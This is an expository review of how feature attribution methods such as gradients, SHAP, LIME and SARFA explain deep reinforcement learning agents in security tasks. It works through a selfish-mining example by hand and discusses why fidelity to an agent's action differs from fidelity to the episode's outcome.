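# The limits of feature attribution for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents in security

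## Reinforcement learning agents in security tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. The method appeals to security researchers because many of their problems are sequences of moves against an opponent. *SoK*, a systematic review of the field (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), selected 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Fifteen are about training agents to create samples that evade a detector, fifteen about intrusion detection, ten about fuzzing and web security, and seven about autonomous network defence.

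Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why it made a decision. Feature attribution tries to explain the decision by scoring how much each part of the agent's input contributed to the output. Critics object that these scores often misstate what drove the action. They add that even a correct account of one action does not explain the outcome of a long sequence of actions, and that it gives developers little help in fixing a faulty agent. Judging these objections requires knowing the agent's inputs, its outputs and the reward it was trained to maximize.

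### The basic terms

One example is a simulated attacker that spreads through a company's computers. The computers form a chain, each giving access only to the next, and the attacker starts in control of one.

The *state* is the full situation at a given moment: all the machines, their weaknesses and who controls them. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the machines it holds and their direct neighbours. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, such as trying to connect to a neighbour. The *transition* is the resulting change of state, which may be partly random. The *reward* is the number the simulator assigns after the action. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, and the *return* is the total reward collected in it. Some papers confusingly call the return the "final reward", although it covers every step. The *policy*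 is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes.

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually modeled as Markov decision processes, which assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and that the agent sees the whole state. Security tasks often break the second assumption because intruders hide. McFadden and colleagues found that 20 of the 66 papers they reviewed clearly ignored this problem and another 20 partly ignored it.

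Feature attribution can only score features that are in the agent's observation. One of the agents that McFadden and colleagues retrained builds test inputs for web applications. Its original design used a single feature for several different HTML tags. When they gave each tag its own feature, the observation grew from 47 values to 53 and the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% across 20 runs, though the confidence intervals overlap. An attribution for the original agent could at best have shown that the merged feature mattered, without identifying which tag was responsible.

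The agent also needs some estimate of the reward that still lies ahead. *Value functions* provide it. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*, R(s,a) is the immediate reward, and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the state changes to *s'*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* fixes the first action and lets the policy choose from then on:

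$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

The *advantage* is the difference between them, so how much better the action is than the policy's average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the attacker controls every machine but the last. Its half-trained policy either connects to the last machine or repeats an attack on a machine it already controls, each with probability 0.5. Connecting always works, earns 5,100 points and ends the episode. Repeating an attack earns no points and leaves the state unchanged. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the state's value satisfies V = 0.5 × 5,100 + 0.5 × 0.8 × V, so V = 4,250. The Q-value is 5,100 for connecting and 0.8 × 4,250 = 3,400 for repeating. Subtracting V gives advantages of +850 and −850, respectively.

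A pointless action can still have a high Q-value, because the agent will get another chance. A value function averages the return over everything that might follow, so the return of any one episode may be far from that average.

The most common training algorithms in this literature are deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). A DQN outputs an estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. PPO trains a network that outputs a probability for each action, and during training the agent draws its action from these probabilities. An attribution method explains a network's output, so its scores measure contributions to estimated future reward for DQN and to the probability of an action for PPO.

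### Four tasks

*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares explanation methods on four simulated tasks that differ widely in how much the agent observes and how long an episode lasts.

The smallest task is selfish mining. In a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, miners compete to add blocks to a public chain and earn a reward for each block that stays in it. A selfish miner holds new blocks back and publishes them later, wasting other miners' work. The agent observes the length of its private chain, the length of the public chain since the two split, and the status of the fork. It can wait, give up its private chain, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, or publish enough to tie with it. Its reward is the number of its blocks in the accepted chain.

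In *SquirRL*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) applied deep reinforcement learning to selfish mining. Unlike in most security tasks, an analyst can compare the learned policy with a known best strategy, which earlier researchers had worked out for a single selfish miner with a fixed share of the computing power. The policy came within 1% of the best possible reward when that share was above a quarter, and it mined honestly below that. Because the policy has only three inputs, an analyst could also print nearly all of it as a table, which leaves rather little for an attribution method to add.

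Lateral movement is the task of the running example. Attackers who have broken into one machine of an organisation move on from there to others. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator released in 2021, represents the network as a graph of machines. The agent observes the machines directly connected to those it controls, and its action names the next target and the weakness to try there. Rewards follow the value of the machine gained. In the chain-shaped version each new machine brings 100 points and control of the whole network another 5,000, which together make the 5,100 of the example. A second version has a random layout, and its machines are worth between 10 and 100 points. (Yu and colleagues went on to find faults in this reward design.)

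In malware mutation, the agent alters malicious Android programs to test whether a detector still recognises them. It observes the program's call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and can make four kinds of edit to that graph without changing the program's behaviour. The reward is 1 if the detector misses the new variant, and otherwise minus the number of edges and nodes changed. Taken literally, this formula gives a successful evasion no more weight than one altered edge, so the return would mostly reflect how much the agent edited. Anyone explaining why an episode went well therefore has to specify first whether they mean that the variant evaded the detector or that the return was high.

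Driving is a matter of safety more than security, but Yu and colleagues included it. Their simulator is MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, built to generate varied roads and traffic. The agent observes 240 distances to the nearest obstacle in directions all around the car, along with its speed, heading and position in the lane and the next checkpoints on the route. It controls steering, acceleration and braking on a continuous scale. Li and colleagues define the reward at each step as

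$$R=c_1R_{disp}+c_2R_{speed}+R_{term}$$

with a weight of 1 on forward movement and 0.1 on speed. The last term applies only at the end: +10 for arriving, −5 for a crash or for breaking traffic rules. Yu and colleagues describe a different scale, with +20 for arriving without a violation and −1 for each violation. The returns in the two papers are therefore not comparable, and a step that decides the return on one scale may matter much less on the other.

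| Task | Algorithm used by Yu and colleagues | Output available for attribution | Default episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish mining | DQN | A Q-value for each of four actions | 15 steps |
| Lateral movement | DQN | A Q-value for each available action | 100 steps |
| Malware mutation | DQN | A Q-value for each available edit | 500 steps |
| Driving | PPO | Probabilities over steering, acceleration and braking | 1,000 steps |

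Yu and colleagues set these lengths according to how long episodes lasted on average. The lengths are experimental settings, not properties of the tasks, and Hou and colleagues tested their miners in trials of 10,000 steps. Longer episodes produce more attributions to interpret because each attribution covers one step. A full driving episode yields 1,000 sets of at least 240 scores, or at least 240,000 scores in total.

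### Agents that defend networks

None of these four agents defends a network. Research on agents that do has largely centred on the CAGE challenges, public competitions that came out of a joint programme of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025). Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used a cleaned-up version of the second challenge in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. In this challenge, one agent guards a network of 13 machines. It observes 52 bits, four for each machine, and chooses among 145 actions, such as analysing a machine, removing an intruder, restoring a system or placing a decoy. Bates and colleagues trained agents with both PPO and DQN on episodes of 100 steps. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026)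 describes PPO agents that play games of 200 steps in the same challenge.

The observation in these simulators can leave out what a defender most needs to know. Bates and colleagues point out that an attacker may take over a machine and the defender may clear it within the same time step. The observation at the end of the step then shows no trace of the break-in, so no attribution method can point to it.

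In the fourth challenge, from 2024, five agents defend different parts of a larger network over episodes of 500 steps. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited it in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and found that its scores are harder to interpret than they look. The simulator discards any order to an agent that is still busy with its previous action, and the documented observation does not include the busy signal. It also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, even a discarded one, and the published reward tables omit this deduction. For KEEP, one of the two reference defenders, these deductions made up 41.4% of all points lost. They also traced 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes against the standard attacker to the random draws by which the policy picks its actions. If that holds for other defenders, chance partly explains why a given episode went badly.

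This work is all confined to the laboratory so far. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that chooses its responses by reinforcement learning. Designers of these systems often plan for a human in the loop. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) worry that automated defences overreact to ambiguous signals, and their design hands uncertain cases to a person. That person needs an explanation of what the agent was about to do and the evidence it was acting on.

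### What a developer or analyst wants to know

People who watch an agent misbehave want to know why it took a particular action, why the episode ended the way it did, and what they should repair.

In the earlier example, the attacker holds every machine but the last and attacks one it already owns. Asking why it took this action means asking which parts of the observation led the policy to choose it at that step. Feature attribution addresses that question directly. For instance, it might give a high score to the entry that records who controls the machine.

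Explaining why an episode ended as it did requires looking at the whole run. A wasted move does little harm when 90 steps remain, but the same move on the last step loses the network. In *AIRS*, Yu and colleagues argue that feature scores give little insight into the outcome. They propose a step-level explanation, which ranks the time steps of an episode by their influence on its return. Cheng and colleagues' survey also distinguishes feature-level from step-level methods, but this is not independent support, since two of its three authors also worked on *AIRS*.

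Repair is harder still, because the fault may lie in the policy, the observation, the reward or the simulator. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of simulated attackers see reward curves and success rates but not what produced them. These developers often cannot tell a coherent attack from an agent that accumulates reward through low-value connections. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that earns a high return by locking every account on the network because its reward is badly designed. A correct attribution would list the inputs behind each lockout, but the developer would still have to work out that the mistake was in the reward.

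## How attribution methods score the inputs of a policy

Cheng and colleagues divide feature attribution methods for reinforcement learning agents into those that use gradients, those that alter the input and those that use attention weights. Methods based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, withhold inputs and so resemble those that alter the input.

An invented selfish miner makes it possible to check most of these methods by hand. Its private chain has length *a* = 3 and the public chain has length *h* = 2. To keep the example small, the miner observes nothing else and has only two moves. It can overtake the public chain, a move called overriding, or it can wait. Its DQN has learned these Q-values:

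$$Q(\text{override})=2a+h,\qquad Q(\text{wait})=2a+1$$

In this state the values are 8 and 7, so the miner overrides. Their difference is *h* − 1, so the choice depends only on *h*, and a good explanation should attribute the override to the public chain.

### Gradients

The simplest score is a derivative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write it for an image classifier as

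$$M_c(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where S_c(x) is the network's score for class *c*. For an agent, the class score gives way to a Q-value or to a logit, the raw score that a network gives an action before converting the scores to probabilities. Researchers call the result a Jacobian saliency map, after the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For the miner, the gradient of Q(override) is 2 for *a* and 1 for *h*.

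A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input, but many inputs in security cannot change by small amounts. The defender in the second CAGE challenge, for example, observes 52 bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output may also be flat around the input being explained, which makes the gradient zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* is the only input and must account for the whole output.

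Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x'*, an input meant to carry no information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

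In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so *x* receives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer estimates the average from the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. With a baseline of two empty chains, the miner's scores are 6 for *a* and 2 for *h*, which add up to 8.

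The user has to choose the baseline, and the usual advice for images suits policies poorly. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, for which the model's score is near zero. But if a defender's rewards are all penalties, a Q-value near zero means almost no future penalties, which is close to the best possible outcome rather than a neutral one. A baseline of zeros also gives no credit to any bit that is 0 in the observation, because the factor (x_i − x'_i) is then 0. Yet a defender may leave a machine alone because its alert bit is 0. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a baseline of zeros for their Pac-Man agents and conceded that it has no clear meaning there.

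The straight-line path that integrated gradients uses is also a choice. Any path from baseline to input yields scores that satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight one with a set of axioms that they believed singled it out. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves new characterisations with other axioms. The mathematical case for the method is therefore sound only for someone who wants those particular axioms.

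SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Gradients can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical, so Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, repeat this *n* times and take the average:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n}M_c\big(x+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of samples. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the input's range and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye, on photographs, because they had no correct answer to compare them with. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the clearer map has slightly less precise local attributions. The linear miner's scores stay at 2 and 1. With noise added, a real miner's network would have to evaluate chains of 2.7 blocks, which never occurred in training.

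### Occlusion and blurring

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one region of an image, with a fixed value *b* and records how far the output falls:

$$S_i=f(x)-f(x_{i\leftarrow b})$$

Scoring an input by replacing it and measuring the change in output requires no access to the network's weights. Setting *a* to 0 lowers the miner's Q(override) from 8 to 2, a drop of 6, and setting *h* to 0 lowers it to 6, a drop of 2. The user chooses the replacement value and the size of the region to replace. The size matters because a network may receive the same information from two places. If two alerts report the same intrusion and either is enough to produce the same output, removing one at a time changes nothing, and both get a score of zero.

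The replacement value can also add information. A grey square on a photograph has edges and a colour of its own. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blur a small region of the screen instead of covering it. They first blur the whole frame I_t to get A(I_t, σ_A). A mask M(i,j), which is strongest at pixel (i,j) and fades with distance, then mixes the blurred frame into the original:

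$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\big(1-M(i,j)\big)+A(I_t,\sigma_A)\odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The score of the region is half the squared change in all of the policy's logits, which they write as π_u:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

The sequence I' differs from I only in its current frame, which is blurred. The same formula, applied to the network's estimate of the state's value, gives a second map. The blur used σ_A = 3, the mask had a variance of 25, and every fifth pixel in each direction received a score.

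Blurring makes sense only when neighbouring inputs describe neighbouring places. It could work for the 240 distances around the MetaDrive car, which are ordered this way. A network defender's input bits have no such order, so an analyst has to replace their values instead.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Blurring or masking pixels generally produces an image the game could never draw. The agent never learned how to respond to such an unreachable input, so the change in its output may have little to do with how it plays.

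### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, alters many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier. The user first divides the input into pieces that a person can understand, such as words or patches of an image. The program then switches random sets of pieces off, runs the network on each altered input *z* and records the output f(z). Finally it fits a linear surrogate model *g*, whose inputs *z'* are 1 for each piece left on and 0 for each piece switched off. The fit minimizes

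$$\mathcal L=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here π_x is a weight, not a policy, and it decreases as an altered input's distance *D* from the original increases. The surrogate uses at most *K* pieces, and its coefficients are the scores.

The user has to choose the pieces, what "off" means, the distance and its width σ, the number of samples, and *K*. For the miner, switching a chain off by setting its length to 0 gives coefficients of 6 and 2, the same as occlusion. With *K* = 1, the surrogate would keep *a* and drop *h*, so the explanation would omit the input that decides the move.

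Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the network is highly non-linear near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's random sampling adds further uncertainty. Chen and colleagues decided against LIME for their agents because it was slow and its random alterations may produce states that are invalid in the environment.

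### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion removes a feature while all the others stay in place. The Shapley value instead considers every subset *S* of the other features, adds feature *i* to it and averages the changes in output:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

*F* is the set of all features. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features could join. The two duplicate alerts would each get half the credit, because each makes the difference whenever it joins before the other.

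Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values as feature scores, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They show that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of terms in the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so their Kernel SHAP method estimates the values from a sample, using LIME's regression with different weights.

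A network needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what a "missing" feature is. Lundberg and Lee define f_S(x_S) as the model's average output given the known features. That average is hard to compute, and a common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills the gaps from background data. For a linear model the score then reduces to

$$\phi_i=w_i\big(x_i-E[x_i]\big)$$

where w_i is the feature's coefficient and E[x_i] its average in the background data. If the background states of the miner average *a* = 1 and *h* = 1, the scores are 4 and 1. If they average *a* = 3 and *h* = 1, the scores are 0 and 1 and the ranking is reversed. Neither the policy nor the state has changed. The choice matters a good deal for an agent because the states it visits depend on its own policy, so background data from early in training may differ greatly from data collected later.

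The independence shortcut can also combine values that never occur together, which brings back the problem of unreachable inputs.

Even careful axioms leave room for disagreement. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zeros and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". (Shapley values can also divide up the return of a whole episode, but that answers a different question.)

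### Attention weights

Some agents contain a layer whose output is a weighted mixture of information from different parts of the input. In its standard form the layer computes a relevance score e_i for each location, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and mixes the information v_i accordingly:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j\exp(e_j)},\qquad c=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

The weights α_i can serve as a saliency map without extra computation. However, the layer has to be in the network before training, so the map explains a new agent rather than one the developer already had. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added such a layer to a standard Atari agent and found similar performance. A second design gave maps of higher fidelity but played slightly worse.

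An attention weight also carries less information than the other scores. It has no sign, so it does not distinguish evidence for an action from evidence against it, and it is not specific to any one action. Later layers may also use little of the attention layer's output. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) compared attention maps with the blur method and reported a good match, but the comparison relied on visual similarity.

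### Which output to explain

For an image classifier, the obvious output to explain is the score of the class it chose. Applying the same approach to a DQN means explaining the Q-value of the chosen action, and for the miner most methods then rank *a* first. That ranking is correct for Q(override), which depends more on *a* than on the other inputs because a long private chain is worth a lot whatever the miner does next.

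Huber, Limmer and André (2021) stress in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a Q-value reflects both the value of the state and the value of the action in that state. The miner's average Q-value over its two moves is 2a + h/2 + ½, and Q(override) exceeds this average by (h − 1)/2. The gradient of Q(override) is 2 for *a* and 1 for *h*. The average contributes 2 and ½ to these values, and the excess contributes 0 and ½, so all of the credit for *a* comes from the part that both moves share.

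Huber and colleagues measure the Q-value and the advantage separately. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the policy's average Q-value is the Q-value of the chosen action. The advantage of that action is therefore zero, and so is its gradient unless actions tie for the highest Q-value. A useful contrast has to subtract something else from the chosen action's Q-value, such as the average Q-value over all actions or the Q-value of the second-best action.

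| Output explained | Method | Score of *a* | Score of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(override) | Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Q(override) | Integrated Gradients, occlusion or LIME, with zeros | 6 | 2 |
| Q(override) | SHAP, background averages *a* = 3, *h* = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both Q-values | Half the squared change, with zeros | 36 | 2 |
| Q(override) − Q(wait) | Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Q(override) − Q(wait) | Occlusion with zeros | 0 | 2 |

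The fourth row applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the miner's Q-values, with zeros in place of the blur. Explaining the whole output inflates the score of *a* further here, because removing *a* lowers both Q-values by 6 and the formula counts both drops. SHAP ranks *h* first in the third row only because the background miners happen to have the same *a* as this miner.

The last two rows match what the miner would do. If *h* is 0 and *a* stays at 3, the Q-values are 6 for overriding and 7 for waiting, so the miner waits. If *a* is 0 and *h* stays at 2, the Q-values are 2 for overriding and 1 for waiting, so the miner still overrides.

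The second test is flawed because the preferred action, overriding, is illegal in the state *a* = 0, *h* = 2. Overriding is legal only when *a* exceeds *h*. A miner could reach this state by waiting while others found two blocks, but the network's output for overriding there cannot affect the miner's behaviour. A fairer test raises *a* from 3 to 5. Both moves remain legal, the Q-values become 12 and 11, and the miner still overrides. An attribution that returns one number per feature cannot show that *a*, the length of the private chain, determines whether overriding is available, while *h* determines whether the miner prefers it.

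For a PPO agent the choice is between logits and probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can mislead in the same way as a single Q-value. The probability π_k of action *k* already contains a comparison, as its derivative shows:

$$\frac{\partial\pi_k}{\partial x_i}=\pi_k\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}-\sum_j\pi_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

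The z's are the logits, and the sum is their average derivative under the policy. The drawback is that the whole expression shrinks towards zero when the policy is nearly certain of its action, so the agent would seem to depend on none of its inputs.

Researchers have computed attribution scores from both logits and action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps looked sharper. Chen and colleagues found that scores computed from probabilities were always better at reproducing the agent's actions. For someone who wants to know why an agent acted, reproducing its actions is more relevant than sharpness.

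### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action. Chess positions motivated the method. In one, the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so methods based on the Q-value or the state value mark it as important. SARFA instead measures whether a change to the input hurts the chosen move more than the others.

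The method alters one feature, which turns state *s* into *s'*. It converts the Q-values to relative weights and measures how much the weight of the chosen action *k* falls:

$$P(s,k)=\frac{\exp Q(s,k)}{\sum_j\exp Q(s,j)},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,k)-P(s',k)$$

It then does the same for the remaining actions only, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, a measure of how much their relative weights have shifted. The final score combines the two:

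$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of Δp and *K*, so it is low if either is low. For the miner, the weight of overriding is 0.73 in the original state. Setting *h* to 0 lowers it to 0.27, so Δp is 0.46. There is only one other action, so no weight can shift among the remaining actions and *K* is 1. This gives *h* a score of 0.63. Setting *a* to 0 leaves the weight of overriding at 0.73, so *a* scores 0. The method therefore ranks *h* above *a*, as a developer would want.

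That calculation ignores the rules of the game. Puri and colleagues compare only actions that are legal in both states, and overriding is illegal when *a* is 0, so their formula gives no value for the action it is supposed to explain. If a programmer gave the illegal action a weight of 0, Δp would be 0.73 and the score 0.84, and *a* would rank first again. In simulators where many actions are available only in certain states, the explanation could depend on such coding choices.

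The scale of the rewards also affects SARFA's scores. In the lateral movement example, the Q-value was 5,100 for connecting and 3,400 for repeating an attack. The exponentials turn this gap into weights of practically 1 and 0. Shrinking the gap from 1,700 points to 100 would still leave Δp at practically zero, so SARFA would not detect the change unless the analyst rescaled the Q-values first.

The factor *K* lowers the score of a feature that mainly affects the other actions. In the chess position, this removes from the explanation a black pawn whose absence would make a different bishop move attractive. But a feature that makes the alternatives worse may be why the agent chose its action. For example, a defender might restore machine A because machine B looks clean, and the bits describing B would then belong in the explanation.

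Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players. The players solved 72% of them with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that SARFA highlights pieces that help people find the right move, though these may not be exactly the pieces Stockfish relied on. Huber and colleagues' results are more relevant to the choice of output. In their tests on Atari agents, SARFA was best at capturing the advantage and occlusion was best at capturing the value of the state, although the ranking depended on how they altered the image. The other methods regularly highlighted the game's score display, which is informative about a state's value but has little bearing on the next move, while none of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted it.

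### Action reconstruction

Chen and colleagues argue that scores for a single action do not explain why the agent chose it over the others. Their alternative asks which action each feature favours. It computes an ordinary attribution for every action and assigns each feature *i* to the action that it supports most:

$$G(s)_i=\arg\max_k\, g(s,f_k)_i$$

Here g(s, f_k)_i is the score of feature *i* for the network's output for action *k*. A piece of food west of Pac-Man, for instance, might be assigned to "go west". Each feature counts as a vote for its assigned action, and the action with the most votes is the reconstructed action. One version counts only features within a certain distance of the agent, while another counts all features but gives them steeply less weight as distance increases. The user chooses how to measure distance, based on knowledge of the game.

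This works well for the miner. Under occlusion, *a* contributes 6 to both Q-values, so it favours neither move. The public chain contributes 2 to overriding and 0 to waiting, so it favours overriding, which is the move the miner makes.

The measure of success is agreement, the share of states in which the reconstructed action matches the agent's. Chen and colleagues tested several attribution methods on Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout, using at least 6,000 frames for each game. Replacing one feature at a time gave the highest agreement in most cases, ahead of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Chen and colleagues suspect that those two methods scored lower because they average over inputs that correspond to no real state.

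Agreement is useful because it is a number and does not depend on anyone's impression of a picture. But it can be high for the wrong reasons, because a vote among nearby features may predict the right move without resembling the network's own computation. Applying the method to security would also require a new measure of distance. For lateral movement, this could be the number of connections between two machines. The two chain lengths in selfish mining have no such measure, so an analyst would have to give them equal votes.

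## What fidelity means and how it is measured

Researchers offer many measures as evidence that an explanation is faithful, including agreement between a reconstructed action and the agent's own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, takes faithfulness to mean reporting what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same input, and notes that researchers have measured this in several ways that are not equivalent. For agents, "what the model does" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a single action or everything that follows from it.

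### Fidelity to the action and fidelity to the outcome

Suppose that an agent observes o_t at step *t*, takes action a_t and finishes the episode with return *G*. An analyst then asks what would have happened under some change *c*, such as a cleared alert. The effect on the action is the change in its probability:

$$\Delta_{\text{action}}(c)=\pi(a_t|o_t)-\pi(a_t|o_t^{c})$$

where o_t^c is the altered observation. The effect on the outcome is the change in the return:

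$$\Delta_{\text{outcome}}(c)=G-\mathbb E[G^{c}]$$

G^c is the return when the episode resumes from step *t* with the change in place and the policy plays to the end. The formula uses the average of G^c because chance may affect the later steps. An explanation's *fidelity to the action* is how well its scores predict Δ_action, and its *fidelity to the outcome* is how well they predict Δ_outcome. A DQN picks its action deterministically, so the gap between Q-values can replace the probability. The change can also be a different action at step *t*, in which case only Δ_outcome is of interest.

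These definitions are incomplete until they specify which changes count. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first requirement and methods that alter the input fail the second.

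An explanation can be faithful to an agent's action without being faithful to the outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. Without the direction, the car would turn at random, so the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. The direction therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the distance has a value of 0 because the car ignores it. These values correctly explain the turn, but they would be wrong as an explanation of the journey's length, which the sign at this junction does not affect because the routes to the left and right are equally long.

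The car ignores the distance on the sign, but an observer could use it to predict how long the journey will be. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate explanations of predictions from explanations of outcomes. This matters for any method that trains a second model to predict the return, because that model may rely on information that helps predict the return but does not affect it. Beechey and colleagues also argue that earlier work with Shapley values often left unclear which of these it was explaining, and that none of it explained outcomes.

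### Plausibility, surrogate accuracy and usefulness

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with human intuition. Puri and colleagues recorded which chess pieces human experts considered important and compared them with the pieces that saliency maps highlighted. Huber and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not the agent's. The difference matters most when the agent is faulty. If a network defense agent reacts to an irrelevant bit, a correct explanation will look wrong to an expert, who may then distrust the explanation instead of the agent.

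Much of the reinforcement learning literature instead uses "fidelity" to mean the accuracy of a surrogate model. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) both define it as the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action.

A surrogate can have 100% fidelity and still rely on the wrong input. The selfish miner in the earlier example prefers to override whenever the public chain *h* has at least two blocks. Suppose that in every recorded state its private chain *a* is one block longer than *h*. The rule "override if *a* is at least 3" then matches the miner in all of those states, although *a* has no effect on its preference.

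Even as a measure of imitation, a single score may not show which parts of an agent's behaviour a model reproduces poorly. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to simulate the episodes of an agent under test and checks separately whether it reproduces the agent's actions, the sequence of states and when the episode ends. The model predicted actions fairly well in a parking task (R² = 0.82, where 1 is perfect) and less well for a car steering by camera (0.64). That was enough for its purpose of picking out situations worth testing in the real simulator, but it would be a weak basis for explaining a particular crash.

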